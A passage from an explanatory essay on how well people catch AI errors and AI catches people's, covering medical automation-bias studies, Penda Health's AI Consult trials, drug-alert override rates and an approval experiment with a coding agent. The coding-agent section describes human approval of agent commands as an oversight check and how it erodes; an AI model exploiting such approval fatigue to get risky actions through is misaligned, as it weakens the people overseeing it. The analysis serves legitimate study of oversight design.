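Suppose the AI system proposes 300 milligrams for the patient with failing kidneys and explains that this is the normal dose for someone weighing 60 kilograms. In a primed check, the clinician starts from 300 and looks for a reason to change it, which psychologists call *anchoring*. Because the explanation mentions the patient's weight but not the kidneys, the clinician confirms the weight, feels reassured and has no prompt to open the blood test. Someone who had to calculate the dose from scratch would be more likely to go through the whole chart.

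Fluent writing can make an AI system's errors harder to catch. When colleagues are unsure, their notes often contain hedges or gaps that alert the reader. A language model can write just as smoothly when it is wrong, so the reader loses that clue. NEJM Clinician, which summarises medical research for doctors, calls this the "fluency trap".

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues tested whether doctors trained in AI would catch errors in its advice. The 44 doctors, all in Pakistan, had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. In the summer of 2025, they diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. They could consult advice from ChatGPT (GPT-4o), and about 70 per cent did. Half the doctors received the advice unaltered. For the other half, the researchers planted serious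 errors in the advice on three cases.

Doctors given unaltered advice scored 84.9 per cent on diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3 per cent. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The doctors' leading diagnosis was right 90.5 per cent of the time with unaltered advice and 76.1 per cent with flawed advice.

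These averages include three cases on which both groups received sound advice. If the planted errors lowered accuracy only in the cases that contained them, and the two sets of cases were equally hard, the second group's leading diagnosis was right in only about 62 per cent of the affected cases. The effect was probably even larger among doctors who read the flawed advice. The course did not fully protect doctors from flawed advice. A later trial with 72 doctors, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested whether warning cues would help.

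The gap is hard to interpret because the trial had no group without AI advice. Correct advice must have helped some doctors get cases right that they would have got wrong alone. Part of the gap therefore comes from help that the second group never received, so Qazi and colleagues probably overstate the problem when they attribute the gap to automation bias.

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a randomised simulation, compared doctors who could see an AI system's suggested diagnosis with doctors who could not. The system suggested a diagnosis in every consultation. When the suggestion was wrong and visible, doctors made the same mistake in 29 of 51 consultations (57 per cent). When it was wrong and hidden, they made the same mistake in 19 of 47 (40 per cent). Chance could explain the difference. Even if the difference is real, it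 implies that doctors would have made most of these mistakes without seeing the suggestion, because the cases the system got wrong were hard for them too. Hiding the suggestion until the doctor has decided can prevent only the mistakes that come from deferring to it.

Deferring to an AI system is often the right choice. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians diagnosed ear conditions from images, then saw an AI system's answer and could change their own. Across 1,300 assessments, they corrected 384 of their initial errors and abandoned a correct diagnosis that the system disputed only 13 times. When they rejected the system's answer, their final diagnosis was right 32 per cent of the time. Professors of ear medicine accepted a conflicting answer less often than doctors in training (66 per cent against 82 per cent), but they were still right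 in only 42 per cent of the cases where they rejected it.

With a system that accurate, a clinician who became more suspicious of it would mostly produce false blocks. Medical Economics describes *algorithm aversion*, the tendency to override an algorithm's advice even after learning that it is more accurate than one's own judgement, and reports that the effect is strongest among highly trained experts, including doctors. To use the human key well, a person has to recognise which cases to doubt, which is much harder than being more suspicious overall.

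### Trust, shared effort and rare errors

Trust in an AI system also grows with experience. A long run of correct proposals is good evidence that the next will be correct too. But those proposals may all have been for routine cases, and a clinician can then trust the system just as much with a patient whose case is unusual.

Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, studied this kind of trust with a factory task. They analysed the work of 42 students who each searched 320 pictures of circuit boards for defects. Some worked alone. The others believed that a robot arm had already inspected each board and marked the defects it found in red, but the researchers had scripted the marks. The robot appeared to mark all 72 defects correctly in the first 240 pictures, then missed five of 24 in the last 80.

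Students working alone found an average of 4.2 of those five defects, and students working after the robot found 3.3. The researchers blurred the pictures except for a small square that the students moved with a mouse, so they could measure how much of each board the students examined and for how long. Both groups uncovered around 90 per cent of each picture and took about the same time. Both said they had put in a lot of effort and felt responsible for the task.

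The students beside the robot seem to have looked at the defects without noticing them. Cymek and colleagues compare them to airline pilots in an earlier study, most of whom looked at the display showing the autopilot's mode but did not notice that the mode was wrong for the situation. A hospital could therefore learn little from a log showing that a clinician opened the blood test before approving a dose, or from asking the clinician whether they had checked carefully.

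The robot's perfect record is one possible explanation. Another is social loafing, which also weakened the checks of less experienced nurses working in pairs. If someone else has already searched the board, a second search adds less, and nobody can easily tell how hard the second person tried. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, because the students in the robot group had a partner that was also reliable. Research on human pairs suggests that the partner's record matters. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* cites experiments in which people did not loaf when checking after a moderately reliable partner, and others in which people worked harder when their partner performed poorly.

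The sample was small, all the participants were students, and the difference was less than one defect per person. The robot alone would have let five defects through. The students who followed it cut that to 1.7, but would have cut it to 0.8 if they had searched as well as the students who worked alone. On these figures, inattention roughly doubled the number of defects that got through, though the second check still stopped most of those the robot missed.

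As an AI system gets better, its errors become rarer, and people are worse at finding rare things. When almost everything odd turns out to be harmless, a sensible person wants stronger evidence before raising an alarm. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) examined mammograms from 758 women, half of whom were diagnosed with cancer within two years. In ordinary screening, where cancer is rare, specialists had recalled 61 per cent of the women with cancer. When other specialists read the same images as a set in which half the women had cancer, they recalled 81 per cent.

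This came with many more false alarms, as the second group recalled a third of the healthy women, compared with 2 per cent in the original screening. Nobody had told them how common cancer was in the set, but Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think they gradually realised and lowered their threshold without meaning to. Other differences may have contributed, since these specialists had no earlier images to compare and their decisions did not affect whether any woman was called back. When they read the set again six weeks later with an AI system's opinion shown, they found 16 cancers they had missed the first time but missed 39 they had found before. The system's threshold had been set to suit ordinary screening, and the specialists moved towards it.

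As an AI system improves, its errors become rarer, and people get worse at catching them. A clinician who catches 80 per cent of 200 wrong orders may not catch 80 per cent of 20. If the rate fell to 60 per cent, eight wrong orders would get through instead of four. That is still far fewer than the 40 that got through before the system improved, so patients gain overall, but by less than the system's improvement would suggest.

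Experiments may overstate how well people catch an AI system's errors. Qazi and colleagues planted errors in half of the advice that one group could consult, but few hospitals would keep a system that was wrong so often. Doctors who see one error in several hundred outputs have less reason to expect another.

### Approving a coding agent's commands

Approval fatigue is easiest to study in software, where people approve small actions all day and computers record every click. Anthropic's Claude Code is an AI agent that writes programs and runs commands on a developer's computer. In its manual mode, the agent asks for permission before it acts, so the developer holds the human key. Developers may have to give permission dozens or hundreds of times a day.

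According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97 per cent of the agent's requests to run commands. That figure alone is weak evidence of careless checking, because most commands are harmless and a perfect checker would approve nearly all of them. Users reject 39 per cent of the agent's plans, which set out what it intends to do. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people scrutinise plans more closely. They may, but a developer can also reject a sound plan because he or she wants something else, and few people have preferences about a routine command.

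Anthropic's experiment is better evidence. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They knew they were taking part in a coding study, but not which behaviour it would measure, and they worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The dangerous command did not run, even if the tester approved it.

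Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) stopped the dangerous command. Testers stopped about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. An automated checker stopped most of the same commands.

Anthropic published these results to explain why it was replacing manual approval with its own automated checker as the default, so it had a commercial reason to show that people do badly. The main result is still hard to dismiss because it is so simple. Six in seven people approved a command that the researchers had chosen because it was obviously dangerous. The decline over a session is less certain. Anthropic does not say how the vendor chose when to insert each dangerous request, and people who click through requests quickly will reach their fiftieth sooner. Some of the decline may therefore reflect which people were still receiving requests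 late in a session, rather than how tired each person had become of them.

Fatigue can also lead people to stop checking altogether. Sixty-two per cent of Claude Code users have at some point either turned off permission requests or told the agent to stop asking about the most powerful commands, which go straight to the computer's operating system. A quarter of interactive sessions begin with the requests switched off. A hospital that counted only its clinicians' approvals would miss this, because the least patient clinicians would have turned the requests off.

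Attention probably falls in medicine too, because clinicians also approve long runs of mostly sound items while trying to get on with something else, and they already override many of the drug warnings that interrupt them. The figure of 13.6 per cent does not apply to clinicians, because the testers had no patient in front of them and nothing of their own to lose, while a doctor is legally and professionally responsible for the drug orders they sign. Doctors have also usually met the patient, so they know things that a tester in an unfamiliar project does not.

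Other differences make the clinician's job harder. A command that deletes a database looks dangerous to anyone who understands it, but 300 milligrams looks like an ordinary dose until someone reads the blood test results. Anthropic still recommends that people review an agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems.

### What doctors catch in AI-written text

In 2025, Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care doctors a task much closer to their daily work. In a simulation, the doctors reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patient messages and could edit each one before "sending" it. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reports that four of the drafts contained errors. One misspelt a drug's name, and another gave outdated advice about COVID-19 vaccines. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth mistook a child's diabetic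 ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, for a stomach bug.

PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that 20 doctors missed, on average, two thirds of the four faulty AI drafts. At least 13 doctors missed each error, and only five dealt with the case of ketoacidosis. One doctor caught all four errors. Afterwards, 90 per cent of the doctors said they trusted the AI system's performance and 75 per cent thought the drafts were safe to use.

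All the doctors worked from drafts, so the study cannot show how many would have missed the ketoacidosis when writing their own replies, though some probably would have. But the AI system itself introduced the misspelt drug name and the vaccine advice, and the doctors only had to remove those errors.

Between 35 and 45 per cent of the doctors sent each faulty draft unchanged. Since at least 65 per cent missed each error, at least four doctors in each case edited the message and left the error in. Evidence from real clinics often counts edits, but an edit does not show that the doctor caught the error. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that doctors in live pilots seldom used AI-drafted replies and edited nearly all of those they used. These doctors may have been more careful than those in the simulation, but they may also have been shortening drafts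 that were too long.

*Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) describes a trial in a children's emergency department that measured both edits and errors. Researchers randomly assigned 153 children to have their discharge documents prepared in the usual way or drafted by a language model. Doctors reviewed and signed the drafts, and edited 48 of the 58 AI drafts in the final analysis, which looks like careful checking.

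The doctors removed 18 of the 22 statements that the model had added without support, but corrected only six of the 22 abbreviations that it had expanded wrongly. Overall, they caught 24 of the 44 errors, or 55 per cent, but this average is far from the rate for either kind. An invented statement stands out to a doctor who has just seen the child, while a wrongly expanded abbreviation appears where the reader expects a medical term and usually looks like one. "MS", for instance, can stand for multiple sclerosis or for mitral stenosis, a narrowed heart valve, and either reads naturally in a list of past illnesses. The researchers rated none of the errors left in the doctors' records as seriously consequential, in either group, though a study of 117 patients could easily have missed a rare error with serious consequences.

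*For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, cites a study of notes dictated to speech-recognition software, in which human review cut the rate of clinically significant errors from 63.6 to 7.8 per cent. Such software often produces obvious nonsense. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* describes an AI scribe, a program that listens to a consultation and drafts the note, used by Dutch cardiologists. It turned the stomach drug pantoprazole into "plantenzorg", which means plant care, a mistake few doctors would sign off on. The same scribe once wrongly added advice to continue chemotherapy, which a hurried reader could more easily accept because the patient had mentioned having cancer. Omissions are even harder to catch, according to *For the record*, because the reader has to notice something that isn't there.

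People may also check polished drafts less. NYU Langone Health, a hospital group in New York, tried AI-written summaries of patients' stays on 100 admissions. Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'* reports that junior doctors changed a smaller share of the AI drafts than of summaries written by doctors, yet senior doctors found more inaccuracies in the AI drafts. If the hospital had measured quality by the amount of editing, it would have rated the AI drafts higher.

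Most data from ordinary clinics cannot be used to calculate a catch rate, because nobody independently counts the errors that doctors miss. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* covers a 2024 pilot in which 31 doctors used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes and assessed 356 of the drafts. They found omissions in 18 per cent of those drafts and invented content in 11.5 per cent, according to *Beyond accuracy and time saved*, a review of hospital AI. In 5.3 per cent they found an error that could have caused serious harm if uncorrected. These figures include only the errors that doctors noticed when a survey asked them to look, so the true rates are probably higher. The doctors typically changed 9 per cent of a note's text.

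British family doctors differ widely in how often they correct their AI scribes. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey that included 141 current users, 41 per cent said they corrected nearly all their AI-drafted notes and 16 per cent said they corrected a tenth of them or fewer. The second group may have better software or patients with simpler problems, or they may be reading less closely. Some errors do get through. *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the patients' watchdog Healthwatch England found scribes recording the wrong drugs and diagnoses. Doctors still adopt such tools. *Phase 1 Implementation of LLM-generated Discharge Summaries showing high Adoption* (Nadalini, Mehri and colleagues, 2026) describes this at a Dutch hospital, but high adoption doesn't show how carefully doctors check the drafts.

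The evidence is thinnest for medical orders, where a missed error can reach the patient within minutes. By February 2026, Oracle's clinical agent could listen to a consultation and draft prescriptions, tests and referrals for the doctor to approve (HLTH, *Oracle Health Clinical AI Agent Adds Automated Order Creation Features*, 2026). No field study seems to have measured how many wrong AI-written orders doctors catch.

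A small study of pharmacists offers some encouragement. In *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review*, an AI system raised warnings about 77 prescriptions, 15 of them false alarms by the researchers' standard. The pharmacists rejected ten of the 15 and wrongly dismissed only one real problem. Their record may be better, because pharmacists working with the system had flagged all three prescriptions that an expert panel first passed as sound and later judged faulty. But the pharmacists knew from each warning which prescription to examine and what might be wrong with it, while a doctor approving a page of AI-written orders has to find the faulty one without that help.

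## How well do AI systems catch people's errors when their warnings can be ignored?

When an AI system checks a person's work, the person can usually dismiss its warning and carry on, so the AI does not hold a second key. The largest tests of this arrangement come from Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, where a language model checks clinicians' notes during the visit. Doctors who later read the notes found fewer errors when clinicians had the tool. A randomised trial did not show that patients did better, and clinicians fully followed only a fifth of the most serious warnings.

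### How AI Consult works

Most Penda patients see a clinical officer, who has no medical degree but diagnoses and prescribes independently after three years of training and a supervised internship. The first version of Penda's tool, AI Consult, ran only when the clinician pressed a button to send the notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o for advice. Clinicians used it in 47 per cent of visits between July and September 2024. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* found that some skipped it because they felt confident about the case, so they got no warning if they were wrong.

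Clinicians who did ask for advice often left their notes unchanged. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) had doctors review 1,469 of these visits. The advice led to no change in 62 per cent of them. In 362 visits, the clinician kept to a potentially harmful plan despite helpful guidance from the model.

The model's advice was potentially harmful in 115 visits, and the final notes reflected it in 67 of them (58 per cent). By the researchers' count, clinicians acted on only 22 per cent of the beneficial advice. This difference may overstate how strongly clinicians preferred bad advice. The researchers reviewed the cases they had classed as major safety concerns and found that most involved omissions, such as the model endorsing a wrong treatment already in the notes. A clinician can follow that kind of advice by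 doing nothing, whereas most beneficial advice requires a change.

Since January 2025, AI Consult has run automatically. Whenever the clinician fills in the field for the main complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis or drugs and moves on, the software sends the record so far to the model, which returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action, on average in under three seconds. A green tick means that the model found no problem. Yellow marks a moderate concern, which the clinician can open or leave. Red is a soft stop, a warning that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing but can override without changing the plan.

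Penda first tried running the check only when the patient was about to leave for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then clinicians had often explained the plan to the patient and felt awkward taking it back.

NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes a case in which the tool helped. Clinical officer Vyonne Njeri thought a four-month-old boy had a cold. The tool showed a yellow warning about his raised heart rate and suggested checking his heart. Njeri listened with a stethoscope, heard an abnormal sound and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect.

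### Fewer errors in the notes

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) reports on a study of 39,849 visits across 15 clinics. Penda, the clinics' operator, randomly gave the warning tool to about half the clinicians in each clinic. For the rest, the model ran without showing its warnings, so the researchers could see which ones those clinicians would have received. OpenAI funded the study, and several of its staff co-wrote the paper.

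A panel of 108 doctors, 29 of them from Kenya, read the notes of 5,666 randomly chosen visits without knowing that the study involved an AI tool. They scored the history, tests, diagnosis and treatment from 1 to 5, counting a 1 or 2 as a clinically meaningful error. During the main seven-week period, clinicians with the tool made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors (95 per cent confidence interval 7 to 24) and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors (7 to 18) than those without it.

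The published figures imply that diagnostic errors fell from about 35 to 29 per cent of visits, and treatment errors from about 57 to 49 per cent. So the tool prevented a treatment error in roughly one visit in 14, but about half of visits still had one.

The raters often disagreed about what counted as an error. Pairs of doctors who read the same notes scored between 0.22 and 0.29 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Random disagreement like this would tend to hide a real difference between the groups rather than create a false one. Note length is a more serious concern, because a fuller note can make the same care look better. Clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes, with a median of about 600 characters by the end of the study compared with 490.

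Penda also tracked how many visits were "left in red", meaning that at least one part of the record still had a red warning when the model last checked it. At first the rate was 35 to 40 per cent whether or not clinicians were shown the warnings. Penda's reviewers found the warnings generally sound. Penda then made the software faster and more reliable, asked respected colleagues to coach the others, and told clinicians how they ranked against their peers. The rate fell to 20 per cent among clinicians who were shown the warnings and stayed at about 40 per cent among those who were not.

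Treatment errors followed a similar pattern. The reduction was 4 per cent in the first month, which could be chance, and 13 per cent in the main period. Coaching probably helped, but by then clinicians had also had more practice and the software was working better. The study cannot separate these causes.

The clinicians' first attempts improved too. With the tool, the share of visits in which the first check of at least one part of the record produced a red warning fell from 45 to 35 per cent, while the share without the tool stayed at 45 to 50 per cent. This is some evidence against the worry that people take less care when they know a machine will check their work, though the improvement may be partly due to clinicians learning to write notes the model would not flag.

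The colours were a useful but rough guide to the quality of care. The raters found treatment errors in 68 per cent of visits where the final treatment warning was red, 54 per cent where it was yellow and still 34 per cent where it was green. If red warnings had blocked treatment, they would have held up treatment that the raters considered acceptable in nearly a third of those visits. The colour had no clear relationship with the rate of errors in the choice of tests.

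### Readers of notes and doctors who saw the patient

A study in Nigeria is a reason for caution about ratings based on notes. For *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) asked 21 community health workers at two clinics to examine 660 patients and write care plans, then revise the plans after reading a language model's feedback. The plans were only for research. A physician examined and treated each patient separately, and later compared the two versions of the plan without being told which one the model had influenced.

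The physicians found errors in 64 per cent of the original plans. The model's feedback lowered this by about one percentage point, which could easily be chance. Academic doctors reviewed the plans for 59 of the patients using only the written records, and judged that the feedback had cut the share with errors by 16 points. The physicians who had treated those 59 patients found a drop of only 4 points, which could also be chance.

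The academic doctors may have been right. Much of the difference seems to have come from patients with high blood pressure, for whom the model recommended more treatment. The academic doctors had more training and may have judged the long-term risks better, while the treating physicians had met the patients and may have doubted that the extra treatment would work for them. Penda's raters also worked from notes, so doctors in the room might have seen a smaller improvement.

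The health workers were also poor at telling the model's good advice from its bad advice. They followed 37 per cent of the recommendations that would have brought their plans closer to the physician's, and 34 per cent of those that would have moved them further away. Yet they reported a model error in only 0.5 per cent of visits, perhaps partly because they had to write an explanation each time. If people follow good and bad warnings at nearly the same rate, persuading them to follow more warnings will help only if most of the warnings are good.

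### Did patients do better?

In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult between April and July 2025. They enrolled 9,691 patients and analysed 9,347. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned care at a higher level, and being harmed by a missed diagnosis or a wrong prescription.

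Treatment failed slightly more often for patients whose clinicians had the tool (102 of 4,693, or 2.2 per cent) than for those whose clinicians did not (94 of 4,654, or 2.0 per cent). After adjustment for the clinic and the clinician, however, the odds of failure were lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08).

The likely reason is that the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. The researchers randomised clinicians rather than patients, and some clinics ended up with far more patients in one group. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw a clinician with the tool and 401 saw one without it. At Pipeline, the numbers were 90 and 585. If treatment fails more often at clinics like Zimmerman whoever is working there, the raw comparison unfairly counts those failures against the tool. An invented example with two clinics shows how this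 can reverse a result:

| | Failures without the tool | Failures with the tool |
|---|---:|---:|
| Clinic A | 10 of 250 (4%) | 30 of 1,000 (3%) |
| Clinic B | 10 of 1,000 (1%) | 2 of 250 (0.8%) |
| Both clinics | 20 of 1,250 (1.6%) | 32 of 1,250 (2.6%) |

The tool reduces failures at each clinic but looks harmful overall because most of its patients are at the clinic where failure is common. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. The trial's adjusted figure deserves more weight because it accounts for such differences, but it is based on only 196 failures.

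The trial had too few failures to detect anything but a large effect. The researchers had planned it to detect a halving of the failure rate, from 2 to 1 per cent. The confidence interval makes a halving unlikely, and also an increase of more than about 8 per cent in the odds of failure. The central estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. At four cents a visit in model fees, preventing five failures per 1,000 patients would cost about $8 per failure. The results are therefore consistent with a very worthwhile benefit, but also with none. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

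Better decisions may also have little effect on patient outcomes. In NIHR Birmingham Biomedical Research Centre's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026), Alastair Denniston, another of the researchers, points out that many primary care patients have illnesses that clear up without much treatment. These patients can recover even if a clinician gives them the wrong drug. The comparison group may also have benefited from AI, since Penda had offered its staff an earlier version of the tool in 2024 and some of them had probably learned from it.

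A panel of Kenyan family doctors reviewed the notes from 2,000 visits. With the tool, the odds of a better rating were 1.74 times as high for the diagnosis and 1.71 times as high for the treatment plan. More specific measures of prescribing didn't improve. For example, 42 per cent of patients with a fever received the right antibiotic treatment (or none, if none was needed) with the tool and 46 per cent without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. These measures covered small groups of patients, so the tool may have improved other care. The higher ratings may also partly reflect better notes.

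### What happened to 1,000 red warnings

Agweyu and colleagues also had the panel examine 1,000 pieces of advice that came with red warnings. The doctors judged 91.8 per cent of them definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4.2 per cent unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. They rated the rest neutral.

Clinicians fully followed the advice in 19.5 per cent of cases, partly followed it in 57.3 per cent and did not follow it in 23.2 per cent. The panel considered the clinician's response justified in only 28.4 per cent of cases. At least 289 of the 716 unjustified responses must have been cases of partial compliance, even if the panel objected to all 232 refusals and all 195 cases of full compliance. The most common problem was probably that the clinician followed some of the advice but left out something that mattered.

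How much this weakens a check depends on the kind of action. Suppose an AI checker flags 160 of the 200 wrong drug orders in the earlier hospital example, and clinicians respond as they did at Penda. If an order is corrected only when the clinician fully complies, the warnings stop 31 errors. If partial compliance is always enough, they stop 123. A wrong dose leaves little room for compromise, since the clinician either changes it to a safe one or does not. If the checker held a key, it could block all 160 wrong orders, but it could also block correct orders that a clinician would have let through by dismissing a mistaken warning.

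Clinicians can have good reasons to resist a red warning. One at Penda complained that the tool flagged injections even when the notes said the patient was vomiting and could not keep tablets down. The tool may also flag a sound decision because the notes omit the reason for it. Still, the panel reviewed both the warnings and the responses to them, and judged most of the responses unjustified.

People fail to act on some warnings because they never see them. During the first month of the 2025 study, an infant with vomiting, fever and low blood oxygen died after a visit in which the model had produced several red warnings, including advice to give oxygen. Korom and colleagues could not tell whether the clinician had seen them, because the software did not yet display red warnings reliably.

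An AI key over the clinician's orders would not necessarily have helped this child either, because the error was an omission, which a key cannot stop. A warning can at least remind a clinician to measure a pulse, order a test or give oxygen, so a system with a key would still need to give such warnings.

### Warnings about medicines

Prescribing software has long warned doctors about drug interactions and unusual doses, usually by applying fixed rules. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* cites a median override rate of 87 per cent for interaction alerts, and *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* reports that rates above 90 per cent are a consistent finding across health systems.

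A high override rate can reflect bad alerts as well as careless doctors. One academic medical centre's software produced an average of 48 alerts per admission, and reviewers later judged 92 per cent of them clinically insignificant. A doctor who responded perfectly would therefore have overridden 92 per cent, but would have had to pick out the four or so alerts that mattered from the 44 that did not. The hospital withdrew the system and redesigned it to produce 75 per cent fewer alerts. Better warnings are necessary but evidently not enough. At Penda, more than nine in ten red warnings came with sound advice, and clinicians still seldom followed it in full.

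More selective alerts can do much better than the usual interaction warnings. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers warnings about common painkillers for patients whose genes make them break the drugs down slowly. Between 2020 and 2024, clinicians overrode 882 of 2,361 alerts (37 per cent). They overrode 60 per cent when the patient had taken such a painkiller before, but only about 4 per cent when the patient had not. This difference suggests that clinicians were weighing the warning against the patient's history rather than dismissing it automatically. They may have reasoned that a patient who had already taken the drug safely could take it again, though that is not always right, since harm can build up over time.

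The form of the alert also seems to matter. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* describes a hospital system with three levels of alert. The system intercepted 96.9 per cent of the prescriptions that triggered a mandatory alert, 54.2 per cent of those that triggered a warning and 1 per cent of those that triggered a reminder. The hospital assigned different levels to different problems, so some of the gap may reflect how serious the problems were. Warnings still intercepted more prescriptions in total than mandatory alerts did, 37,039 compared with 3,321, because warnings were much more common.

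*The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* reviewed 69 studies and found that almost all reported better prescribing, and that most of those measuring patient outcomes reported a benefit. The reviewers found the one study of dosing for patients with poor kidney function particularly convincing, and suggested that doctors may take these alerts seriously because they know how much the dose matters. A warning that doctors can dismiss might therefore work well for these patients, provided the software has their blood test results.

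Language models could check prescriptions for problems that fixed rules miss, but they still make many mistakes. *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety* tested five versions of such a checker on 91 error scenarios from 16 medical specialties. A pharmacist working with the best version got the best results. Together they found 61 per cent of the errors, and 57 per cent of the problems they flagged were real. For errors that could cause serious harm, the pair was 1.5 times as accurate as the pharmacist alone.

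Giving the warning to a pharmacist also prevents the doctor who wrote the prescription from simply clicking it away. In China, according to *Performance of large language models in prescription review*, someone must review and approve every prescription before the pharmacy dispenses it, and a hospital may have thousands to review in a day. A language model that warns the reviewing pharmacist still cannot block the prescription itself, but it is advising someone who can.

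None of these systems can tell whether someone has picked up the wrong vial, because the prescription may be correct. A camera might catch this mistake. *Low-cost head-mounted camera system for medication-error detection* describes a device for operating theatres in Uganda, where barcode systems are often too expensive. Its parts, including a camera, a small computer and a buzzer, cost about $100. Such a device could compare the vial's label with the intended drug while the person is preparing the injection, when there is still time to put the vial back.

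## What happens when a machine can block a person's action?

A block works even on someone who ignores warnings, but it also stops people when the machine is wrong. Researchers have tested this half of mutual approval least with modern AI, so most of the evidence comes from simpler automation, such as prescribing rules, limits on share trades and flight software that moves an aircraft's controls. These systems show how people react when software blocks them and how much damage software can do when its data are wrong, but not how well a language model would judge a drug order.

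### A block on two drugs

Patients who take the blood thinner warfarin with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole are much more likely to bleed. In 2006, Brian Strom and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania began a randomised trial of a "nearly hard stop" on ordering the two together. According to Penn Medicine, the university's hospital system, the software blocked the order unless the clinician certified, by a deliberately inconvenient method, that the patient needed both drugs. The comparison group had the hospitals' usual safeguard, in which a pharmacist intervened.

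The trial covered 1,981 clinicians, whose orders triggered the rule 342 times in six months. Clinicians gave up 111 of the 194 orders that the software blocked (57.2 per cent), meaning they did not enter them again within ten minutes. In the comparison group, they gave up 20 of 148 (13.5 per cent).

The block clearly changed what clinicians ordered, but whether it improved their decisions is less clear. Some patients, including some people with HIV, need both drugs, and if a doctor gave up on ordering a drug that such a patient needed, that would have counted as a success. The ten-minute limit may also overstate the block's effect, because a pharmacist who changed a doctor's mind an hour later would probably not have counted.

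The university's ethics board stopped the trial early because four patients in the blocked group had waited for drugs they needed, two for the antibiotic and two for warfarin. The delays lasted up to three days, according to International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*, although none of the patients came to harm. The board had at first rejected the trial because it thought the block would so obviously work that withholding it from the comparison group would be unethical.

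At the comparison group's rate, clinicians would have given up about 26 of the 194 blocked orders. The block therefore stopped roughly 85 more, or about 21 for each delayed treatment. It might have done more good than harm if several of those 85 patients would otherwise have had a serious bleed, but the trial's main measure was orders rather than bleeding. The hospitals went back to having a pharmacist call the doctor, and about 300 of their patients a year still received both drugs.

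Clinicians could override this block, and did so 43 per cent of the time. Hospitals can also make warnings harder to override by requiring a password. Nasuhara, Sakushima and colleagues (2015), in *Physicians’ responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides*, studied a Japanese hospital where doctors had to enter one to override a drug interaction alert. Entering a password takes more effort than a click and records who made the decision, but the doctor still decides alone.

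*The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a wider review of 69 studies, groups soft and hard stops together as alerts that demand a response, so its totals cannot show whether blocking works better than warning. Its results do suggest some caution about the whole field, because alerts improved prescribing in 50 of the 56 non-randomised studies but in only 8 of the 13 randomised trials. Only 11 of the 69 studies reported patient outcomes. Seven of those found a benefit, and one found a rise in infections after surgery, which its researchers considered acceptable. The review counts Strom's trial among the other three.

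In most studies, checks on a single measurable fact improved prescribing. Six of the seven studies that isolated the effect of checking doses against a permitted range found an improvement, as did nine of the eleven on alerts that used laboratory results. Blocking a tenfold overdose would require only a dose-range check.

### The trade that passed 711 warnings

In May 2022, less than two years after the mistaken Revlon payment, a trader at Citigroup's London broker-dealer ran into both soft and hard stops on the same order. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) later fined the broker-dealer a total of £61.6 million. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) traces the order through each of the firm's systems.

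The trader meant to sell $58 million of European shares, but typed 58 million into the field for units of a share index instead of the field for the value in dollars. The software built a basket of 349 orders worth $444 billion. Before continuing, the trader checked the figure that should have shown the basket's value. But a price feed was down, so the software multiplied 58 million units by a default price of minus one and displayed −58,000,000, the number the trader expected. Other fields on the screen showed the correct total.

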